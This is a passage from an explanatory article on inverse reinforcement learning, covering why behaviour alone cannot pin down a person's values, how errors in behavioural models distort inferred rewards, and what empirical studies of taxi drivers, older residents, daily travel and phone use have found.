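Observing Anna in new environments does not help here. Suppose the Boltzmann-rational Anna had a rationality of −1, so that she chose worse actions more often, and her rewards were reversed, so that coffee was worth −1 point and a tired day was worth 3. She would still drink coffee on 48% of afternoons in the old office and 73% after the switch to decaf. An assistant that believed the original version would protect her sleep, while one that believed the reversed version would ruin it.

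Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits can generate Anna's policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
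2. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards takes only a few symbols, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to contain detailed information about which of Anna's actions are mistakes, and how serious they are.

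The last step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. The argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But even without the conjecture, the third step shows that simplicity can't reliably separate Anna's wishes from their opposite.

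This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the result, considers two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No evidence will ever change their relative probability, but either theory will do for making predictions. With preferences the ambiguity matters, because two explanations can predict the same behaviour and imply opposite ways of helping. If the observer starts out thinking the sensible explanation is a thousand times as likely as the reversed one, the odds will still be a thousand to one after a lifetime of data, so the observer's confidence in the sensible explanation comes entirely from the prior assumption.

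Few people believe that Anna gets everything backwards, but Steinhardt and Evans give a more ordinary example of a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of hypothetical circumstances, so testing him in all of them would not disprove it. Yet most of us would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. One could object that he does value smoking and is mistaken about himself. The record fits both views, so choosing between them requires some idea of which of his wishes should count.

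Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table showing what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this easy version wide open. An AI system that only predicts people accurately will end up imitating them, including their mistakes. To do better than a person by that person's own standards, the system needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't provide one.

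### What could fill the gap

People still guess each other's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that an IRL system would need some too.

The modest assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones rules out the most absurd explanations, including the reversed Anna. Researchers can then add specific human biases, such as hyperbolic discounting or limited planning, and estimate their strength together with the rewards. They can also start with a roughly rational planner and let a machine-learning system adjust it to fit people's behaviour. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expects such models to improve but never to become fully accurate, so it matters how much damage small errors do. This approach also requires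 someone to decide what counts as a bias. Calling steep discounting a mistake, for example, favours what Anna wants when she plans ahead over what she wants at the coffee machine.

Developers could try to start from a broader prior based on shared human psychology, since people often, though not always, agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A system built on such judgements would depend partly on whose judgements were used. Some researchers hope to avoid this by treating biases as the best use of a limited brain. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same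 as evolution's.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. If she is judging by her cards, she expects to win and probably wants the money. If she is judging by Bob's manner, she expects to lose and may want to please him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, but the calculation behind the call is different. Taking this option means accepting that behaviour is not enough, and it requires a way to tell what the processes in a human brain represent.

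Speech can provide some of the same information, for example if Anna says she wishes she could give up her afternoon coffee. Formally, though, speech is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes everything she would say. Her words help only if the observer assumes that they are better evidence of her values than the fact that she keeps drinking the coffee. Many people would give more weight to choices that she has thought over, discussed with others or tried out for a while. A long record is more likely than a short one to include such choices, but the record doesn't establish that they deserve more weight. What people say in surveys and comparisons also needs interpretation.

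The least ambitious reply is to give up on recovering values in general and aim for good decisions in a limited domain. Christiano accepts that IRL can work where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right, as when someone drives from one place to another. He thinks it probably can't be used this way to design a city, run a company or set good policies. Even a small domain may be unsuitable if it contains a temptation, as Anna's afternoons do.

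## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

Some errors in a behavioural model barely change the inferred reward function, while others reverse it, so how accurate the model has to be depends on the kind of error. A longer record can also make the observer more confident in the wrong reward function.

### Alice and her deadline

Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point on the day she works and receives a reward R for completing the task, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. An observer wants to find R. Alice waits eight days and does the task on the ninth.

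Suppose the observer assumes that Alice's choices are optimal apart from random noise. If R is above 1, she gains nothing by waiting, so the chance that she waits is at most about one half on any given day and about 1 in 64 for six days in a row. If R is below 1 and there is little noise, she will almost certainly wait all six days. Six days of waiting therefore multiply the odds that she doesn't care about the task by about 60. In Steinhardt and Evans's calculation, the observer is by then very confident that the task is worth less to her than the work it takes. When she finishes on the last day, the observer can explain the whole sequence only by assuming that her choices are very noisy, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

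To see why, suppose that Alice gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), that R is 2.5, and that it arrives the day after she works. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She puts it off, intending to do it tomorrow, and makes the same choice each day until the ninth, even though the reward is two and a half times as large as the effort. On the ninth day she can no longer put it off, so she works, because 0.25 is better than nothing.

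A later deadline would make the observer's inference worse, since each extra day Alice waits counts as further evidence that she doesn't care. Observing more deadlines could help. If Alice finished 20 tasks, all on the last day, noise would be a poor explanation, because noisy choices would have spread out the finishing days. An observer comparing the two models would then favour discounting. But an observer who had never considered discounting might add a feature for deadline days and conclude that she enjoys working on them.

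### Ninety-nine boring days

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A theory that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if it gets the details right, such as when the person takes a day off. If it gets two days wrong, it predicts less accurately than the theory that the person enjoys boring tasks.

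Statisticians usually score a theory by the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose the boredom theory predicts boring work exactly as often as it occurs in the record. The table gives the probability that the goal theory must assign to each day's actual behaviour to score better.

| Length of project | Days the boredom theory predicts correctly | Probability the goal theory needs per day |
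|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90% | 72% |
| 100 days | 99% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 days | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The longer the project, the more accurate the goal theory must be. Recording more projects of the same length does not help. If the goal theory gives each day's behaviour a probability of 94%, one 100-day project favours the boredom theory by 1.8 to 1, and ten such projects favour it by about 350 to 1. A shortcut to the goal would expose the mistake, because the boredom theory predicts that the person would ignore it.

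One objection is that real behaviour contains more detail than "does the boring task". Someone revising for an exam concentrates on topics that are likely to come up and skips what they already know. A theory that includes the exam can predict these choices, so its predictions are slightly better every day, not only at the end. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but give a precedent for caution. Linguists expected language models to predict text better if they represented the tree structure of sentences, yet models that predicted each word from the previous few did better. The structure may have mattered too rarely to make up for errors elsewhere. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions that are closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100, though the observer then needs some idea of which predictions those are.

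### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples don't show which errors do serious damage in general. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three behavioural models, assuming unlimited data. In the optimal model, people always take a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model, like the original Bayesian IRL, assumes that all later choices will be optimal, whereas the maximum causal entropy model uses the soft Bellman equation. Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

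| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong level of rationality |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong level of rationality |

The Boltzmann-rational model can work even when it is somewhat wrong. A person who takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random does not fit the model, but an observer who uses it will still find the best policy for that person in the current environment. Alice deviates too far from the model for this to work, because on eight of the nine days her most likely action is to wait, which is not the best action under her own reward function.

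*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under all three models, nearly correct values for the discount factor and transition probabilities do not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate had presumed otherwise in 2023. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. At about 0.5, the two are roughly unrelated. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, none of the models can guarantee an error below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

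Anna's coffee example shows why. Her discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer assumes 0.91. As before, coffee raises the chance of a tired day by 0.4, and going without it is worth 0.08 points more to her than drinking it. An observer who knows that a tired day is worth −3 points to her will infer that a coffee is worth 1.012 points instead of 1, which is a harmless error.

Now suppose the stakes are ten times as high. She loses 30 points on a tired day, and a coffee is worth 10.72. The expected harm from a coffee is 0.4 × 30 × 0.9 = 10.8 points, so she is again 0.08 points better off without it and behaves exactly as before. This time the observer infers that a coffee is worth 10.84 points, which is more than the expected harm. An assistant that used this estimate with her real discount factor would therefore serve her coffee every afternoon.

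The error grows with the size of the rewards that offset each other, so it can exceed the small difference between them that determines the decision. Skalse and Abate similarly raise the reward for one step by β₁x and lower the reward for the next step by x. These changes cancel for a person with discount factor β₁, but for a person with discount factor β₂ they leave (β₁ − β₂)x, and x can be arbitrarily large. Choices such as training for a career may be especially prone to this error because they also set a large loss now against a large gain later.

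A wrong transition model does similar damage when rewards depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate compare a slippery grid with a dry one. On the slippery grid, someone who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these landings. Another takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right but gives 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right is worth 1 point on average under both, so we can't tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery grid. On the dry grid, where every step goes straight, stepping right is worth 1 point under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

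Skalse and Abate's last result concerns small deviations of any kind from the assumed behaviour. A person who drinks coffee on 50.5% of afternoons slightly prefers to have it, and one who drinks it on 49.5% slightly prefers not to, so an unmodelled influence of one percentage point is enough to make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which tiny changes in reward produce only tiny changes in behaviour, can rule out such reversals. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because large rewards can also nearly cancel each other out.

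The observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. If Anna never noticed that her office had started stocking decaf, an observer who counts it among her options will conclude that she dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic. With video, the observer also has to decide what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex has revealed anything about the pilot's values.

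### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too find that tiny deviations can ruin the inference, but their construction needs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the record. Under conditions that they consider reasonable, they prove that

E[ ‖w′ − w‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D

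Here w is the person's true reward weights and w′ the inferred ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those of the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the best-fitting ones. If c is well above zero, a better behavioural model guarantees a smaller maximum error in the weights.

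The main condition, strong log-concavity, requires c to be positive for both the real behaviour and the assumed model. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never cause that person to switch to vanilla. They also assume that only one set of weights fits the data best.

Anna's case shows why this is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems. If the observer has to infer both how much Anna values a coffee and how much she dislikes a tired day from her behaviour in a single office, many pairs of numbers fit equally well. Moving among these pairs does not worsen the fit, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. If the observer already knows how much she dislikes a tired day, c is positive, and the slightly wrong discount factor has only the small effect calculated above. Skalse and Abate's worst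 cases depend on a free choice among reward functions, which Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out.

Most records would fall in between, and their variety would determine how much a modelling error matters. Suppose Anna's office introduces a new coffee, and she drinks it one percentage point more often than her rewards would imply because the new machine is nearer her desk. If the new coffee is decaf, the observer's estimate of how bad a tired day is for her will be off by about 0.14 points. If it is the slightly milder coffee from the earlier example, the estimate will be off by about 0.9 points. Observing more afternoons with the same two coffees would reduce the sampling error, but not either of these errors.

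For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues give a further bound:

D ≤ 2nR |β − β′| / ( (1 − β)(1 − β′) )

where n is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward, and β and β′ the real and assumed discount factors. In Anna's original case, with factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is 13.3, although the actual divergence is only about 0.00002. The bound also gets weaker as people become more patient. Dividing by (1 − β)(1 − β′) multiplies it by about 100 when both factors are near 0.9 and by about 10,000 when they are near 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long-term goals, which are a main reason for wanting long records.

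Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between reward weights. Doubling all the weights changes that distance considerably without changing which policies are better, while the weights for a slight liking and a slight dislike are close together but call for opposite actions. They add that a unique best fit is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues mostly leave open the question of when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues do describe a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Restricting the possible reward functions, for instance to those that use only a few features, might rule out the worst cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

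In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error did stay small when the model was nearly right. They simulated people in mazes who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and found that the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the divergence between real and assumed behaviour. They also used Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, with the pad's position as the unknown goal. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this human policy into an assumed model of near-optimal play, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, without any sudden large errors. However, the goal was a single number, and the improvement came from a copy of the players' own behaviour.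 A researcher trying to improve a model of Anna would not already have such a copy of her behaviour.

### Building in known biases

Researchers have tried to make the behavioural models more realistic. They can't separate a person's biases from their rewards using behaviour alone, so in each attempt they have to add information from elsewhere.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, list possible biases and use Bayesian inference to estimate them together with preferences. Their example is a person walking through a small town to find something to eat. Someone who discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the temptation takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Someone who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the shop, so the detour is evidence that the person prefers the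 café. But the person might instead have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed, so the method also considers false beliefs.

In one test, the walker ends up at a donut shop twice and at a café once, after a detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. They showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. The model's conclusions resemble human judgement, but the walker was fictional and the human judges were almost evenly split. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses.

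Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, concentrate on false beliefs about what actions do. Their method has two stages:

1. The person performs tasks whose goals the observer knows. The observer looks for the beliefs under which the person's actions would be nearly optimal.
2. The observer uses these beliefs, instead of the real transition probabilities, to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

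In a simulated grid world, standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards of a person with false beliefs, but the two-stage method recovered them accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used the inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and adjusted the controls to take the spacecraft there. With this help, the players landed more often and crashed less. This suggests the inferred beliefs were useful, but the experiment did not test whether the method could recover a person's rewards.

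A similar approach might work for parts of a behavioural record. If Anna often misses trains she clearly wants to catch, an observer could learn how she misjudges travel times and allow for that when interpreting her other journeys. But most of her days contain few goals as clear as catching a train. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, so it does not cover the learners Abdel Sadek and colleagues study. In the tasks with continuous situations, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven numbers to describe the beliefs.

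### Routines and learned biases

People also simplify their planning by choosing among routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without considering borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If they take the taxi, an observer who assumes they compared every option might wrongly conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) therefore models people as choosing noisily between single actions and whole routines. The observer sees only the actions, so the method adds up the probabilities of all combinations of routines and single actions that could have produced them.

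Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. Entering some squares carried a small penalty, and the observer had to work out which ones from about 6.7 million possibilities. The driver sometimes reached a destination by first going to a familiar place nearby, which was convenient but not the best route. These detours led to errors in standard Bayesian IRL, but the new method remained accurate. Cundy and Filan then used records of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Allowing for routines made it much easier to predict which article a player was trying to reach. The advantage over standard Bayesian IRL remained even when the method had only vague information about the routines.

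A record covering months would show many routines repeatedly, which should make them easier to recognise. But the number of combinations the method must consider can grow exponentially with the number of places a routine might lead to. Discarding unlikely combinations could save computation, but Cundy and Filan warn that this is safe only if the observer is already confident in the behavioural model.

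Learning people's biases from data would be more convenient than listing them in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge about the biases. Skalse also mentions significant practical challenges, even though Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the rewards in separate steps.

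### When biases help the observer

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational driver stays in the same lane whether or not they like going fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so their behaviour reveals whether they do.

Chan and colleagues altered the Bellman equation in eight ways to represent biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the bias exactly tried to infer the reward function from up to 30 actions at a time. For seven of the eight biases, the observer's inferences were more accurate when the simulated people had the bias at some strength than when they were perfectly rational. The exception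 was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

The example of Alice's deadline has the same property. If she were patient, she would do the task at once if R was above 1 and never if it was below. With the hyperbolic discounting described above, she does it at once if R is above 3, on the last day if R is between 2 and 3, and never if R is below 2. An observer who knows how she discounts can therefore distinguish three ranges of R instead of two. If R is 1.8, the task is worth nearly twice as much as the work, but she never does it, and an observer who assumes she is patient concludes that it is worth less than the work.

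In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person as noisily rational could produce worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior probabilities. Assuming the right kind of bias gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was only roughly right. A record of many deadlines could help an observer estimate how steeply Alice discounts, provided the observer has considered hyperbolic discounting and knows from another source what a few of the tasks were worth to her.

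## What have studies of long recordings found?

Real recordings combine all the difficulties described in the previous sections, but researchers have applied IRL to recordings of taxi drivers, older people at home and ordinary travellers. These recordings range from one day per person to almost five years.

### Taxi drivers over six months

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DHPA*, used GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen, China, to infer separate reward weights for each driver in each month. The records gave each taxi's position about every 40 seconds and whether a passenger was on board. They had recordings from 2014 and 2016, but compared weights only for July to December 2016.

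They divided the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals, which gives about 330,000 situations. In each situation, a driver looking for passengers can stay in the same square or move to one of its eight neighbours. Transition probabilities are hard to estimate for so many situations, so the researchers used relative-entropy IRL, which does not need them. The reward was a weighted sum of ten features:

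- four "profile" features, namely how often the driver visits an area, its distance from the driver's home, the time since the driver's usual start and the time until the usual finish;
- six "habit" features, namely the number of pickups in an area, the average distance and duration of trips from there, the traffic, and the distances to the train station and the airport.

The method assumes that drivers already act nearly optimally, so Pan and colleagues kept only the 3,000 drivers with the highest hourly earnings in each month, estimating earnings from the distance driven with passengers. From the 2,151 who qualified in both July and December, they picked the 200 whose earnings had risen most, 200 whose earnings had hardly changed, and the 200 whose earnings had fallen most.

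No weight changed significantly among the drivers with steady earnings. Among the improving drivers, the profile weights stayed stable, but the weights on pickups and traffic had changed significantly after four or five months. The drivers with falling earnings changed most of their habit weights and, by the end of the year, one or two profile weights. These changes had no consistent direction. For example, most drivers in this group raised their weight on distance to the train station between July and October, but most had lowered it by December.

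The stable profile weights are weaker evidence of lasting preferences than they seem. In December, the median profile weights across all drivers were close to zero, so these features may have had little influence on where people drove. Some of the rise and fall in earnings is probably due to luck, since the researchers picked the extremes of a large group.

The changes in the habit weights are also hard to interpret. Of the improving drivers, 62% lowered their weight on pickups. Pan and colleagues attribute this to crowding in busy areas, where trips take longer. But most of these drivers raised their weight on the traffic feature, which increases with the time a taxi spends in an area. Taken literally, this means they came to prefer congested areas. The group's trend also doesn't hold for every driver in it. One improving driver, chosen at random, raised the weight on pickups, began looking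 for passengers in busy areas during the morning rush, and went from earning 42 yuan an hour to 52.

### Preferences or knowledge?

Suppose a driver cares only about money, and every 10 yuan is worth one point. The driver believes that an hour in a busy area brings in 60 yuan and an hour in a quiet one 40, so the busy area is worth two points more. After a few months, the driver has learned that traffic reduces the busy area's takings to 50 yuan, so its advantage falls to one point. An IRL method that describes areas by their number of pickups will estimate that the weight on pickups has halved, although the driver values money as much as before.

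This is probably the best explanation of the changes among the improving drivers. Pan and colleagues themselves describe the weights as knowledge that drivers gain from experience. Their ten features don't include expected income, so what drivers learn about earning money can only appear as a change in the weights on features such as pickups and traffic. To find a change in values, researchers would need to estimate what each driver expected to earn in each area, then check whether the driver had become more or less willing to give up income for something else, such as working near home.

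The choice of drivers creates another problem. Pan and colleagues picked high earners because the method requires people who have finished learning, but they were interested in the improving drivers because those drivers still seemed to be learning. In Giles and Chan's simulations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert inferred almost nothing about the learner's rewards.

Later the same year, several of the same researchers questioned the assumption of rationality in *Is Reinforcement Learning the Choice of Human Learners?* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that "not all drivers are rational" and tested how drivers respond to experience. For each driver and place, they calculated whether going in a particular direction had earned the driver more than their average after leaving that place. They then checked whether the driver went that way more often in the following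 three weeks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.39 for drivers whose earnings were rising, −0.32 for those whose earnings were falling and close to zero for the rest.

The drivers with falling earnings therefore tended to do more of what had paid badly. An observer who assumed they were rational would conclude that they liked those choices for some other reason. Some drivers may have come to prefer quiet streets, for example, but others may have misjudged which choices paid well, and GPS data alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The correlations also partly follow from how the researchers grouped the drivers, since a driver who does more of what pays well will tend to earn more.

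According to the later paper, two drivers usually share each Shenzhen taxi and change over at about 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. Its analysis separates the shifts. The earlier study modelled the whole day and identified drivers by their taxi, so some of its "drivers" may be two people. If a new driver replaced one of them, the change would look like a change in preferences. Six months of GPS data from one taxi may therefore not be a record of one person's behaviour.

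### Older people at home

*Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Cook, 2020) used longer recordings of far fewer people. Eight people over 65 lived in homes with ceiling motion sensors and door sensors. Four were cognitively healthy, and four had mild cognitive impairment, one of them with early dementia. The recordings lasted between 149 and 1,788 days.

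As in the taxi study, Lin and Cook divided the space into squares and used relative-entropy IRL, but they treated each day as one trajectory. Ten features measured how long the person spent in places such as the bedroom or at the stove, and four measured how active the person was in particular spots. To look for change, they compared the weights from the first two months of each recording with those from the last two. For each feature, they calculated a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large if nothing had changed.

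The average p-value was 0.40 for the residents with cognitive decline and 0.43 for the healthy ones. Lin and Cook conclude that behaviour changed more in the first group, but they wrongly treat a p-value as the probability that behaviour stayed the same. If nothing changes, p-values average about 0.5, so both figures suggest little change, and a gap of 0.03 between two groups of four people is very weak evidence that the groups differ. The gap was larger for the features that measured time, at 0.35 against 0.45. But individual residents did not follow the pattern closely. The one whose weights changed least had mild impairment, and one healthy resident's weights changed more than those of three of the four people in decline.

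Of the 80 comparisons for time spent in different places, five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. Four of the five came from one resident with mild impairment, whose time in the bedroom, kitchen, living room and hallway had changed. These four differences may reflect a real change in that person's life. Lin and Cook acknowledge that few of the changes were significant and suggest that many older people keep to a fixed routine even as their health changes.

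They also trained a classifier to tell from the weights whether a resident was healthy, and report that it was right 84% of the time. That is only 13 percentage points better than always answering "healthy", which would have been right 71% of the time because 148 of the 208 monthly samples came from healthy residents. The paper also reports a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.90 for detecting decline, but with these samples, those figures are compatible with 84% accuracy only if they refer to detecting health. In that case, the classifier missed about 18 of the 60 months from residents in decline. It may also have learned to recognise particular homes, if its training data included other months from the home it was classifying.

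Activity near the toilet and time spent there were the two most important features, together accounting for 55% of the total importance. Lin and Cook point out that some residents in decline had other health and mobility problems, so they may have needed more time in the bathroom. The weights could therefore help to detect poor health, which is itself a privacy problem. But the method represents time in the bathroom as something the person finds rewarding, like time in a favourite chair.

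People also have routines they would like to give up. Banovic, Buzali and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior*, used IRL to model which situations lead people to which actions, partly so that technology could help them improve bad habits. On two datasets, the model predicted what people did, and the relationships it contained matched earlier research. Banovic (2018), in *Computational Method for Understanding Complex Human Routine Behaviors*, added tools for simulating how people would behave in other situations. Such a model could show that Anna goes to the coffee machine after long meetings, but its fit to her behaviour does not show whether this is a bad habit.

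### High rewards for predictable days

Planners want to know how people divide their days between work, home and other activities, because this determines when and where they travel. *Modeling and reproducing human daily travel behavior from GPS data* (2017) proposes fitting an IRL model to GPS data, since travel surveys are infrequent and expensive. *Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals’ daily activity schedules* (2025) adds information about the context of people's travel. But one of the most detailed attempts to interpret the rewards in such a model uses survey data that covers only one day per person.

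Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed the daily activities that 21,936 people in Singapore reported in 2012 and 2013. They divided each day into 96 quarter-hours, each labelled as home, work, school, travel or other. Using adversarial IRL, they trained neural networks to infer rewards from each person's current situation and from characteristics such as age, income and employment. They then used the model to predict whole days for people whose data they had held back. It predicted the right activity for 80.4% of the quarter-hours, compared with 77.3% for a network that copied behaviour without inferring rewards and 74.9% for a standard choice model from economics.

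The reward function helped with prediction, at least modestly. Liang and colleagues also used it to measure how rewarding people's days were. The moment of setting off on a journey had the lowest reward, which they take as a sign that people dislike travelling. Regular school days had the highest total reward, followed by regular working days, and homemakers' days tended to have the lowest.

A less interesting explanation also fits these results. If training works perfectly, the total reward in this adversarial method converges to the logarithm of each action's probability, the same reward function that fitted Anna's coffees without attributing any goals to her. Suppose someone works for eight hours, or 32 quarter-hours, and is equally likely to leave in any of them. The logarithm of the probability is about −3.5 for leaving and −0.03 for staying. If the journey home takes 45 minutes on average,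 the logarithm is about −0.4 for each further quarter-hour on the road.

| Action | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at work | 31/32 | −0.03 |
| Set off | 1/32 | −3.5 |
| Continue travelling | 2/3 | −0.4 |

Under this reward function, setting off has a very low reward and the rest of the journey has a much higher one. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern. If people simply disliked travelling, the whole journey should have a low reward. The explanation would also account for the high rewards of regular days, because a predictable day consists mostly of probable actions. The inferred rewards may therefore reflect how ordinary a day is rather than how good it is for the person.

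The totals are also hard to compare between people. Raising all of one person's rewards by the same amount would not change what that person does, so behaviour is not evidence that a student gets more out of a day than a retired person. Women made up more than 70% of the quarter of the sample with the lowest totals, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this may be because household duties bring little social recognition. Tran and colleagues' warning about childcare and lack of transport applies here too, since the model does not include either as a limit on what people can do.

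Liang and colleagues write that the match between inferred utilities and people's own perceptions "remains largely unexplored". As partial support for their interpretation, they note that people with lower totals tend to have lower incomes. However, the group with the highest totals had the lowest average income, because it was mostly students.

### More people or more of each person

The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues is much larger. It used 110 million trips, and its largest reward model had 360 million parameters. The suggested routes matched the routes people took 16–24% better than the existing approach's did. This shows that IRL can produce useful results from real behaviour on a very large scale.

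The dataset is large because it contains many trips, but it doesn't follow anyone for a long time. With more than three parameters for each trip, the model can represent that drivers avoid a particular junction, but it describes drivers in general. If Anna always takes the coast road home because she likes the view, her trips will hardly affect the model's weights. An assistant that plans her journeys would need to know that she likes the view, though a navigation service may not.

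The clearest evidence that data about the individual help comes from a study of phone use that did not infer rewards. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over 28 days in 2021 and covering 1,837 hours of use. Software turned the screenshots into short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a separate language model on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. The model received the person's last 16 actions, retrieved relevant notes from its memory of that person's earlier behaviour and predicted the next eight actions.

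A second language model scored how closely each prediction matched what happened, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The trained model averaged 0.38. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was given relevant parts of the person's history but not trained on it, averaged 0.27. A score of 0.5 means roughly the right activities with some details or steps wrong. The trained model scored at least that on 17.1% of its predicted sequences, and on about 26% of those it was most confident in. The scores could probably be higher, since the model was small and still improving when the researchers ran out of money for training.

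Shaikh and colleagues also trained a single model on ten people and tested it on five others. It averaged about 0.26 for these five, whereas models trained on each person's own data averaged about 0.38. The test material was not identical, but the gap is large, even though the shared model could also look up each person's past. When the individual models could not look up the past, their average for the same five people fell from 0.38 to 0.32. Most of the drop came from three people, and the other two were about as predictable without the lookups.

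Knowing the individual therefore improved prediction within a single month. The experiment cannot show how much a longer period would improve it further, and Shaikh and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Prediction without values

One of the 20 people used their phone almost exclusively to complete online surveys. This person's model scored 0.46, the joint highest result. The person might need the money, enjoy answering questions or be putting off something more important. All three would lead to the same next tap, so the model's accuracy is not evidence for any of them.

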